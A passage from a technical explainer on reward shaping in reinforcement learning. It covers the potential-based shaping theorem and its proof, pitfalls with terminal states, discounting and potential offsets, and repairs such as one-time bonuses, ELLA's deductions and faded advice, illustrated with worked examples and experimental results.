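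γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(first state). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy. If the starting state is random, the constant is the average of −Φ over the possible starts.

The cancellation preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just which one is best. As Klassen points out, a policy that falls slightly short of the best under R + F falls short by the same amount under R. This matters because training usually stops at a policy that is good but not optimal. Preserving the ranking also exempts potential-based shaping from the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which rules out any bonus that would change the ranking at some weight.

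Without discounting, the last potential doesn't shrink, so the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that this state have a potential of zero.

### The proof for a single decision

The original proof works with the value of each action instead of whole paths. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

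Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The middle terms are the shaping reward F. If Q̂ stands for Q* − Φ, the equation reads

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)],

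which is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the true action values under R + F. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in state s by the same number, Φ(s). If two actions were worth 7 and 5 in a state with a potential of 4, they are now worth 3 and 1, and the better one is still better.

The proof also suggests what to use as a potential. Let V*(s) be the return an optimal agent expects from state s. If Φ equals V*, every state in the shaped task has value zero. The best action earns 0 on average and any other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Parr notes that value iteration, which normally needs many rounds, would then finish in one. A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, but an approximation of V* can still help.

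### Why no other form is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus for moving between states can't be written as a change in potential, it changes the best policy in at least one environment.

Suppose there is no discounting, and two routes lead from the same state to the same final state, but the bonuses on the longer route add up to 0.3 more. No potential function could produce these bonuses, because it would make the total on each route equal the potential of the final state minus that of the starting state. We can then build an environment in which the agent's only choice is between these routes, and the short one earns a goal reward of 1 while the long one earns 0.8. Without the bonuses, the short route is better by 0.2, but with them the long route is better by 0.1.

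The converse concerns *some* environment, and a designer usually has only one, so a bonus of another form may be harmless there, as OpenAI Five's apparently was. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of a task that never ends, where a bonus with the same average for every action in every state can't affect any choice. To check this, the designer has to know how likely each action is to lead to each state. Potential-based shaping is attractive because it doesn't require that knowledge.

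The converse also depends on what the proof assumes about the possible transitions. According to course notes also titled *Reward Shaping*, a 2022 proof by Jenner and colleagues gets a similar result from weaker assumptions than the original.

### The bicycle and the soccer player again

For the bicycle, an obvious potential is minus the distance to the goal, which gives a bonus close to the one Lagoudakis and Parr used. Without discounting, a full circle earns no net bonus because it returns the bicycle to the same potential.

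For the soccer player, let Φ be 1 when the robot has the ball and 0 when it doesn't. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 for gaining the ball and −1 for losing it. If the robot touches the ball and immediately backs off, the loss comes one step later and is discounted by 0.99, so the total is 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. With a plain bonus of 1 per touch, repeating this indefinitely was worth about 50. If the robot keeps the ball longer, it also gets −0.01 for each step of possession, and the discounted total is still exactly zero when it lets go.

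The robot still gets useful guidance, because it receives the 0.99 as soon as it reaches the ball and the deduction comes only later. But the deduction can mislead a robot that has never scored. Shooting gives up possession and so brings a penalty of 1, and the robot has no reason yet to think the shot was a good choice. A potential that also rises as the ball nears the opponents' goal would reduce that penalty, and the theorem would still hold.

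### A bonus for standing still

With discounting, potential-based bonuses can look just like the failures they are supposed to prevent. Suppose an agent is 100 moves from its goal, its potential is minus the number of moves remaining, and γ is 0.99. If it stands still, its bonus is

0.99 × (−100) − (−100) = +1.

It earns this at every step it stands still, so standing still forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 by the accumulation formula.

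Walking to the goal also earns 100 in bonuses, because the total is −Φ(first state) when the goal has a potential of zero. The first move forward earns 1.99, nearly twice as much as standing still, but the bonuses stop when the agent reaches the goal. The table adds a goal reward of 1 and compares four policies.

| Policy | First bonus | Total discounted bonus | Discounted goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
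| Go straight to the goal | 1.99 | 100 | 0.37 |
| Wait 50 steps, then go | 1.00 | 100 | 0.22 |
| Stand still forever | 1.00 | 100 | 0 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |

Only the last column differs, so the agent should go straight to the goal. Even a step backward earns a small positive bonus. Bahrpeyma therefore corrects the common statement that a cycle earns no shaping reward. Both single moves in a cycle and a whole lap can earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

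A designer who plots undiscounted reward would get the false impression that the agent has a reason to stall. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that stands still collects a total of 1,000, while one that reaches the goal collects about 150.

### The original experiments

In slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen describes its experiments on a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move cost 1 point, with no discounting. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Random moves make no progress on average, so an agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step. That gives an estimate of the remaining cost:

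Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8.

Under this potential, a move that brings the agent one cell closer earns a bonus of 1.25, or 0.25 after the cost of the move. A move one cell away earns −2.25, including that cost. An agent that always heads for the goal averages zero, as it should when Φ is close to V*. Ng, Harada and Russell compared this potential with a potential half as large and with no shaping. Both potentials sped up learning, so a rough estimate of V* was enough to help.

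Their second task used numbered flags. Its potential was based on the number of flags collected and the assumption that the agent is, on average, halfway to the next one. They also tried a more finely tuned version, and shaping again sped up learning. These are small, simple tasks in which the designer can work out a good potential on paper, so the results show that the method can help, but not how often it will.

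### A potential is a set of starting values

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates. Suppose one Q-learning agent starts with a table of estimates and receives shaping rewards. A second agent receives no shaping rewards but starts with the same table, with Φ(s) added to the estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts throughout training.

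The proof compares a single update. Q-learning moves its estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, in proportion to the error

reward + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The shaped agent's reward includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is added to its error. The other agent's estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to its error, and its estimate for the current state is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). The two errors are therefore equal, so if the agents have made identical changes so far, they will make an identical change now, and by induction they always will.

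The two agents' estimates continue to differ by Φ(s), but that difference is the same for every action in a state. The common rules for choosing actions depend only on the gaps between the estimates for different actions, so the two agents behave identically under any of them. One rule picks the action with the highest estimate, another does so except for occasional random moves, and a third gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to Sarsa, the algorithm used in the original bicycle experiment.

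Shaping with a potential function acts like changing the agent's initial value estimates, which gives another explanation of the theorem. Under standard conditions, Q-learning reaches the right values from any starting point, so a potential can affect how learning proceeds but not its final result. If an agent stores its estimates in a table, the designer could skip the shaping rewards and set the table's initial values instead. Setting a neural network's initial output to a chosen function is awkward, so shaping rewards remain useful for agents that use neural networks.

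If the potential changes during training, the equivalence breaks down but the theorem still holds. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the theorem holding in this case, because it keeps improving its potential during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues convert arbitrary advice into potentials, and Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) do the same with exploration bonuses in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*.

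### What is left over when an episode ends

In practice most episodes end, and the term γᴺΦ(last state) doesn't vanish. It depends on where the agent finishes, which its actions affect. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a goal reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a goal reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighboring state with a potential of zero, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with no goal reward whenever γ is above about 0.1, which includes every discount factor in normal use.

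The solution is to treat the potential of the last state as zero. An agent that has reached a high potential then loses all of it on its final step, and one that has fallen to a low potential recovers the loss. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but the agent would then keep the potential of the second-to-last state and could still choose its route based on that potential.

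With several agents, a leftover potential can create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In a two-player game that Grześ describes, the first player's opening move either guarantees a reward of 9 or leads to a second step, where the reward is 10 if the players' actions match and −10 if they don't. If the game stops after two moves and the −10 outcome has a large enough potential, the actions that lead to it become a Nash equilibrium.

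A time limit leaves the same term, because the state in which time runs out is the last state of the episode. If that state keeps a positive potential, the agent is rewarded for being in a promising place at the cut-off. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), on shaping for navigation, bounds this term at γᴺ times the largest absolute potential. With the paper's limit of N = 324 steps, the bound is about 4% of the largest absolute potential at γ = 0.99 and 72% at γ = 0.999.

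Grześ would set the potential to zero at the cut-off too, just for that episode. This rule is right for an algorithm that treats the time limit as the end. Many algorithms instead add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. In a shaped task, an accurate estimate is already lower by Φ(last state), which cancels the leftover potential, so setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice. A designer therefore has to know how the training code handles truncation before choosing a rule, because the wrong one brings back a bonus that can change the best policy.

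### Dropping the discount from the bonus

Designers sometimes leave out γ and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), even though the agent discounts its rewards. This simpler bonus equals the correct one plus an extra reward:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The extra part gives the agent a small reward for every step it spends in a high-potential state, so the agent can again accumulate reward by staying there.

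This kept the robot in front of the long wall in the earlier example, where going around it was worth −0.27 and staying put was worth 0. With the discount restored, both policies earn 0.05 in bonuses. The goal reward raises the value of the trip to 0.18, while staying is still worth 0.05, so the robot should go around the wall.

The harm is limited, however, because the extra rewards, discounted over an endless task, add up to a weighted average of the potentials of the states the agent visits. They therefore can't favor one policy over another by more than the difference between the highest and lowest potentials, counting the zero at the goal. Dropping the discount is safe if that difference is smaller than the goal reward the agent would lose by switching away from the best policy. The wall example did not meet this condition, because the potentials differed by about 1 and the goal was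 worth only 0.13.

Designers drop the discount because the correct bonus often has the wrong sign. When all potentials are positive, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential earns a negative bonus, because discounting takes away more than the improvement adds. When potentials are negative, a small retreat earns a positive bonus, like the step backward in the standing-still example. The undiscounted version always rewards improvement and penalizes retreat, which gives the agent a clearer signal while it is learning but loses the guarantee about the best policy.

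### Shifting and scaling the potential

The standing-still agent had a potential of minus the distance to the goal. Adding 100 to the potential of every state except the goal would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but it would greatly change the rewards the agent receives along the way. Standing next to the goal, where the potential is now 99, gives a reward of −0.99 per step. Entering the goal gives the agent its reward of 1 but loses the 99 of potential, for a total of −98. That is still the best choice, since standing there forever gives a discounted total of −99. But an agent whose estimates start at zero will receive −98 the first time it reaches the goal, and it won't return until it has learned that everything else is just as bad.

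A negative potential makes the opposite mistake possible, because any ending, even a fatal one, earns a bonus that cancels it. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, an agent crosses a grid with lava, and one of the potentials is based on straight-line distance. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total bonus, so they differ only in the goal reward, which an agent that has never reached the goal has not experienced.

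Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when the first bonuses point the right way. Suppose every estimate in a Q-learning agent starts at the same value Q₀. The first update raises the estimate for an action only if

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

The bonus should therefore be above this threshold for moves toward the goal and below it for other moves. If the task subtracts 1 point per step and the estimates start at zero, a good move with a bonus below 1 will get a negative estimate, and the agent will try something else next time.

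Even a perfect potential can fail this test. Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents with initial estimates of zero learned quickly, but those with initial estimates of 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the estimates start too high, each action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. With estimates that start too low, the agent repeats the first poor action it tries because that action looks better than the untried ones.

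The designer can correct the mismatch by adding a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every non-final state. This raises the bonus for each move between non-final states by b, which the designer can choose to make up for the step reward and the initial estimates. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments with a goal reward of 1 and no cost per step, only the agents with the matching b found the best policy within 250,000 steps.

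With a cost of 1 per step, the results were less reliable. At γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of zero, the matching shift is −20, so any step that ends an episode earns an extra 20, including the step on which the time limit runs out. Some agents found the goal very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier episode had been cut off. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off protects the best policy in theory, but here it led these agents to learn to go to the wrong place.

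The shift had a similar effect with neural networks. In the cart-pole task, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, and potentials shifted with b at or below zero helped it learn. With b above zero, performance stayed close to the minimum, probably because a positive b makes the potentials strongly negative, so the agent gets a large bonus for dropping the pole. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent gets a reward of -1 for every step. Of the shifts tested, b = 1 worked best, as the formula predicts, and only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably.

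Müller and Kudenko show that the potential also has to stay between 0 and 1 when only the goal earns a reward, equal to 1, and the estimates start at zero. If the potential goes above 1, the agent loses reward the first time it reaches the goal, and if it goes below 0, the agent gains reward by ending the episode anywhere else. So a large bonus weight can keep the agent from learning, even though the theorem allows any weight. They also made the potential grow exponentially toward the goal, so that whether an improvement earns a bonus depends only on its size, not on where it happens. With γ = 0.95 and the base of 32 they used, any improvement of more than about 1.5% of the original range earns a bonus.

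A potential can also be wrong about which states are promising. Parr points out that a terrible potential wastes exploration and slows learning, but that the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. The agent benefits from this only if training runs long enough. Wiewiora's equivalence means that using a poor potential is the same as starting with poor value estimates, and an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need exponentially long to find the goal. If training time is fixed, a designer may not be able to tell whether an agent is slowly unlearning a bad potential or has the wrong reward.

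### A running humanoid

Robotics researchers mostly use direct bonuses, which reward the robot at every step for being in a good state. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested whether the potential-based form is better. They trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. The baseline reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement and falls. They added bonuses for keeping the torso upright, the body at a height of 0.6 meters, and the legs straight and symmetrical. One group of agents earned these bonuses directly, and another earned only the changes in them.

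Jeon and colleagues ran each version ten times and compared the agents on the baseline reward alone. The potential-based agents learned only slightly faster and finished with slightly higher reward, so the large speed-ups reported on grids did not appear here. Their variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct bonuses and 2.03 without any. Agents without bonuses ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of bonus corrected this.

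The clearest difference was in sensitivity to the bonus weight. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one bonus at a time from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, and performance changed far less with potential-based bonuses than with direct ones. When direct bonuses were large, the robot ran worse in order to collect them. The bonus for staying upright hurt performance most, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct bonus kept the robot at an average height of 0.596 meters, almost exactly the target. The robot trained with potential-based bonuses ran at 0.639 meters and earned more baseline reward, though the one trained with direct bonuses followed the commanded speed most closely.

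The theorem doesn't strictly explain this result, because Jeon and colleagues dropped the discount from the bonus after finding that it made learning unstable. They therefore tested the simpler rule of rewarding changes instead of states. The comparison of weights also slightly favors that rule. Changes over a hundredth of a second are small, so the bonus may be small next to the baseline reward even after a tenfold increase. But the bonuses did straighten the robot's legs, so they were strong enough to affect its behavior. Even without a proof, a bonus that tolerates a hundredfold range of weights is a considerable practical advantage for a designer who has been tuning them by trial and error.

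### Two potentials for the same safety rule

A recent experiment shows how much depends on the choice of potential. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a task policy together with a backup policy, which learns to avoid breaking a safety rule and takes over when an action looks too risky. A small machine with 22 states, called an automaton, tracks how close the agent is to a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli tried two ways of assigning potentials to these states, on a grid world with colored zones and bombs.

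One method calculated the potentials automatically by running value iteration on the automaton with a lower discount factor. The other counted the steps needed to return to the automaton's initial state, which encourages the agent to get back there quickly. With the potentials from value iteration, learning was slightly unstable and the agent settled on a worse result, while the step counts made learning more stable. Both methods use the same formula for the bonus, so the formula alone didn't ensure good learning.

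Neither method fully meets the theorem's conditions. The step-counting potential is infinite in the states that represent a violation, while the theorem requires finite values. The backup policy doesn't discount future costs until a violation occurs, so if the bonus used an ordinary γ below 1, its terms would not cancel exactly. That mismatch could have contributed to the poor result with the automatic potentials, though the paper doesn't test this. The comparison covers only one environment, so it can't establish which method is better in general.

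## Capping, cancelling and fading bonuses

Potential-based shaping requires a designer to rate how promising every state is, but a lot of useful knowledge doesn't come in that form. A designer may know only that picking up a key is a good idea, or that the agent should explore more. Several fixes keep bonuses for such behavior and limit their harm by giving them only once, taking them back later or phasing them out.

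### Paying each bonus once

Letting the agent earn each bonus only once per episode stops it from looping to collect the same bonus again, which is why the city-navigation agent's designers used this rule. The rule also limits accumulation, because n bonuses of size λ add up to at most nλ, however long the episode lasts. The rule doesn't suit a bonus for every second the agent stays upright, because the bonus would then give no guidance after the first second.

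Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the robot's 10 by 10 grid has an alcove that adds 10 moves to the trip, and the robot earns the bonus for entering it. At γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 0.84 in goal reward and the route through the alcove earns 0.76. If the robot enters the alcove on its tenth move, any bonus above about 0.09 gives the detour the higher total return.

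### ELLA and taking bonuses back after a success

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) removes the incentive for detours by taking the bonuses back when the agent succeeds. The agent follows written instructions in BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles. If told to put the red ball next to the green key, for example, it can earn a bonus for going to the red ball. One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction. Another learns during training which simple instructions help with which harder ones. The agent earns a bonus λ the first time it completes each relevant instruction in an episode.

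If the agent succeeds at step N, its final reward is

r_N − Σ γᵗ⁻ᴺλ,

where r_N is the goal reward and the sum runs over the steps t at which it earned a bonus. The factor γᵗ⁻ᴺ is greater than 1 and works like interest. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 that the agent earned 50 steps before the end costs it 0.165 on the final step, which is worth exactly 0.1 when discounted back to the earlier step. A successful episode therefore has the same return as it would without bonuses.

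An agent that fails keeps its bonuses. Cancelling them too would protect the best policy, but every failed episode would then have a return of zero, and Mirchandani and colleagues feared that this would weaken the guidance. They instead limit the size of the bonus:

λ < γᴴr_H/n.

Here H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, and n is the number of simple instructions. An agent that collects every bonus but never succeeds earns at most nλ, which is less than γᴴr_H, the smallest return from any success.

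The limit on λ can be very tight. In one of the puzzles, H is 128, there are 36 simple instructions, and a success at the last step earns 2 points, compared with almost 20 for an immediate one. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Mirchandani and colleagues used, λ has to be below about 0.015. They suggest relaxing the limit when the designer knows more about the task. For instance, if the best policy never needs more than 20 steps and only five simple instructions apply, λ can be as high as 2.8.

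Under the relaxed limit, failing earns less than the best policy, but it can earn more than succeeding slowly. With λ = 2.5, an agent could collect nearly 12.5 points in bonuses by completing the five simple instructions early. If it then succeeded only at step 100, it would lose all of them and have a return of about 2.2. A beginner that can only succeed slowly would therefore get a higher return by failing.

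Even the strict limit can fail when success depends on chance, because its proof assumes that a good policy is certain to succeed. Suppose the robot's last move before the goal fails half the time and ends the episode. The direct route is then worth 0.42. If the alcove pays a one-time bonus of 0.3, the route through it is worth 0.76 after a success, when the robot loses the bonus, and 0.27 after a failure, when it keeps it. The average is 0.52, so the robot should visit the alcove first, since the bonus partly makes up for a failure. With a time limit of 100 moves, the strict limit on this bonus would be about 0.37, so a bonus of 0.3 is allowed even though it changes the best policy.

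In tests on six BabyAI tasks, with three runs per method, ELLA learned faster than an unshaped agent when the task was to place one object next to another or find the right key for a locked door. It made no difference on a set of tasks hardly more difficult than the simple instructions, and helped only slightly on a task with more than 1.5 million possible instructions. ELLA also needs a classifier that correctly recognizes completed instructions. Cutting the training data from 15,000 examples to 2,000 did no harm, but with 100 examples the classifier was right only 66% of the time and the agent failed to learn properly.

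### Learning a potential from advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted designers to be able to write advice as an ordinary reward, such as 1 for every move right or down, and have the algorithm work out a potential. If A(s, a) is the advice reward for taking action a in state s, they need a potential for each action in each state such that

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

Rearranging this gives Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), the Bellman equation for an agent whose reward is −A. The potential is therefore the negative of the total discounted advice reward that the agent can expect from that point on, and a standard algorithm can estimate it while the agent learns the main task. If the agent earns an advice reward of 1 at every step forever, the potential settles at −100 for γ = 0.99. The bonus is then 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, which equals the advice reward.

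On the 20-by-20 grid, agents that received the same advice as a plain bonus got worse with practice, but this version learned much faster than an unshaped agent. It also did best of the methods tested on the cart-pole task, balancing the pole reliably after 30 episodes.

However, once the potential has settled, the bonus equals the advice reward on average, so the agent is training on R + A, the same sum that can reward the agent for looping. The good result on the grid covers only 100 episodes with helpful advice, so it doesn't show that the method leaves the best policy unchanged.

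Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in Harutyunyan and colleagues' proof. A potential for states lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, but a potential for actions can lower some more than others, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that it should add back the initial potential, Φ₀, and set this to zero so that no correction would be necessary. But Φ₀ is the right correction only for the agent's first action. For an action at a later time t, the remaining bonuses add up to −Φₜ(s, a), and by then the potential is no longer zero.

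The error can be larger than the value of the goal. In one small grid where the goal was worth 1, Behboudian and colleagues recorded a potential of −1.22 for an advised action after 60 episodes. Without the correction, the action would look 1.22 better than it was.

They tested the consequences on a 2 by 2 grid with a bad adviser that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method failed to settle on the best route, even with more random exploration. With the correct potential added back, the agent found that route.

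But when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an unshaped one. Its action values reflected bonuses calculated from older potentials, while the correction used the latest potential. The advised action mentioned above had a potential of −0.15 after 10 episodes and −0.45 after 20. If the action's value still reflected the older figure, adding back the newer one would leave the action with a penalty of 0.30. The agent started finding the best route only after the potentials began to stabilize, at around episode 50.

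Once the potentials have settled, the correction removes the advice and leaves the true action values. A fixed potential can still help because it works like a set of initial estimates, but this potential starts at zero, so it gives the agent no useful initial estimates.

A changing potential also needs care when an algorithm relearns from stored moves. Bahrpeyma explains that the bonuses cancel only if each one uses the potentials from the moments when the agent left one state and arrived in the next. If the code later updates the arrival potential but keeps the old departure potential, the bonuses no longer cancel. Updating both restores the correct form, but every update then slightly changes the shaped task.

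### Fading the advice

The alternative that Behboudian and colleagues propose, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its action values Q from the goal reward only. It separately learns K(s, a), the total advice reward it expects after each action, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξK(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode. After about C episodes it reaches zero, and the agent chooses actions by Q alone. The advice never enters the reward, so neither accumulated bonuses nor loops can change the best policy. Sarsa then converges to the right values under its usual conditions, which include continued exploration.

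On the 2 by 2 grid, the agent found the best route with both good and bad advice. Good advice sped up learning only slightly, since even an unshaped agent learned this task within a few episodes. With bad advice, a fast fade (C = 5) worked best, but the agent also recovered soon after a 50-episode fade.

The benefit was clearer on larger tasks with good advice. On the 20-by-20 grid and on cart-pole, the agent learned faster than it did with either unshaped Sarsa or the corrected learned potential. Behboudian and colleagues later found the same on Mountain Car. The advice on the grid was the same reward that had trapped agents in a loop.

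The designer has to choose C, and the best choice depends on the quality of the advice, which the designer may not know. The experiments with bad advice also used only a four-cell grid. While ξ is high, bad advice can keep an agent away from the goal, so the agent may learn almost nothing about the goal reward before the fade ends. Learning to reach the goal after that is easy on four cells but could take extremely long on a large grid with a rare reward.

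### Taking back exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses usually depend on the agent's history, which a potential defined on states can't express. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), an agent in DoorKey-8×8 receives a bonus of α/n at each step, where n is the number of times it has been in its current situation during the episode. Waiting also increases n. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, one step of delay reduces the discounted value of a goal reward of 1 by at most 0.005, while a second step in the same situation earns 0.0125. The agent therefore gains by waiting up to three extra steps in each new situation.

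Forbes and colleagues pay the bonuses as usual and subtract them all, with interest, on the last step of the episode. If the episode has N steps, numbered from 0 to N − 1, the last step brings a deduction of

Σ γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺFₙ,

where Fₙ is the bonus at step n and the sum covers every step before the last. ELLA makes the same kind of deduction, but only after a success. Here it applies to every episode, so the bonuses always have a discounted total of zero and can't reward either stalling or looping.

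The proof holds for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. That includes most exploration bonuses, but not "empowerment" bonuses, which reward an agent for being able to influence what happens next.

The deduction comes so late that the agent has trouble connecting it to the bonuses. Forbes and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the bonuses keep guiding the agent until it has learned the task. But the agent may also learn to avoid the places where episodes tend to end, including the goal. To reduce this effect, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average bonus at every step, so that the agent no longer collects a steady gain and then takes one large loss. They also tried deducting each bonus after a fixed delay of 1 or 10 steps.

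The table gives their results on DoorKey-8×8 for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995. The time limit is 640 steps.

| Exploration bonus | Training steps to converge | Average episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Deducted at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
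| Deducted after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Deducted after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The plain bonus taught the agent to reach the goal, but by a slow route, as expected from the arithmetic of waiting. Deducting each bonus after 10 steps made episodes much shorter, and the agent learned about five times as fast. But deducting everything at the end was useless without subtracting the average, and the version with a delay of 1 step and no subtraction failed completely when α was 0.02 instead of 0.025. Performance varied this much even though all these versions have the same guarantee about the best policy. The results seem to come from one training run per method and setting, so small differences between them mean little.

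Another test used a grid with a cliff, where the agent didn't need an exploration bonus. Without one, it found the best route, which takes 13 moves, in around 500 episodes. With a plain Random Network Distillation bonus, it needed about 4,000 episodes to do nearly as well and settled on a longer route. Only the agents that had no bonus, or that lost each bonus after one step, took the best route in all ten runs. Agents with the other repaired bonuses sometimes still took a slightly worse route after 5,000 episodes.

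### Long episodes

The deduction needed to cancel a bonus grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. At γ = 0.999, the deduction is only about 2.7. The discounted total is zero in both cases, but *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that PPO, a standard training algorithm, doesn't learn from that total. It uses the reward at each step, sums over short stretches and a rescaled version of the reward, and a huge final deduction can distort all three.

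*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. Agents that had their exploration bonuses deducted at the end of the episode never scored. Deducting each bonus one step later worked better, but those agents still scored significantly less than agents with a plain Random Network Distillation bonus.

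Forbes and colleagues also tried fading the exploration bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. Fading removes the incentive to collect bonuses, but in this game the agents apparently still needed the bonus to keep finding points. The good start probably came from the lower bonus weight during the fade, since agents in another version with half the initial weight also learned faster.

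One new method changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a choice. The agent estimates future goal reward and future bonuses separately. If an action looks worse than the current policy on goal reward but better once bonuses are added, the method lowers its bonus until the action looks worse on both measures. If an action looks at least as good as the current policy on goal reward but worse once bonuses are added, the method raises its bonus. The agent can keep earning exploration bonuses throughout training, and different policies can earn different amounts.

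This method scored higher than the earlier repairs. The most successful version phased in the corrections as the estimates improved, and it also did significantly better than the plain bonus over 20 runs. The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory because it relies on accurate estimates of future goal reward. Those are hard to get in a game where goal rewards are rare, and a wrong estimate could make the method correct the wrong action.

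### The repairs on one small task

Suppose a robot has to pick up a key on its first move and carry it to a goal, which it can reach on its tenth. The goal reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the episode ends after 100 moves. The designer adds a bonus of 0.02 for each move the robot stays upright and 0.1 each time it picks up a key. Dropping the key has no penalty. The robot can also pick up a spare key on its third move, but this adds four moves to the trip.

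The table shows the discounted return of four policies under each repair. The robot that stands still does so after picking up the first key.

| Repair | Go straight to the goal | Fetch the spare key, then go | Stand still | Pick up and drop the key repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 4.45 |
| Each key pays once | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Every bonus pays once | 1.03 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
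| Every bonus pays once, deducted after a success | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All bonuses deducted at the end of every episode | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| All bonuses faded to zero | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

If each key gives its bonus only once, the robot gains no more by looping than by standing still. But it still earns more by standing still than by finishing, because the upright bonus adds 0.02 per step and each step of delay reduces the goal reward by at most 0.01. Giving every bonus only once fixes this, but the robot still gains from the detour to fetch the spare key, which adds 0.10 and reduces the goal reward by about 0.04.

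Deducting the bonuses after a success, as ELLA does, makes the direct trip the best policy. A robot that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.22, from both keys and one upright bonus, while a robot that reaches it on the last possible move earns 0.37.

Deducting bonuses at the end of every episode also ranks the policies correctly, but it puts a much larger penalty on the last step. A robot that spends the episode picking up and dropping the key loses about 12 points on move 100, while one that goes straight to the goal receives 0.70 on arrival instead of 1.

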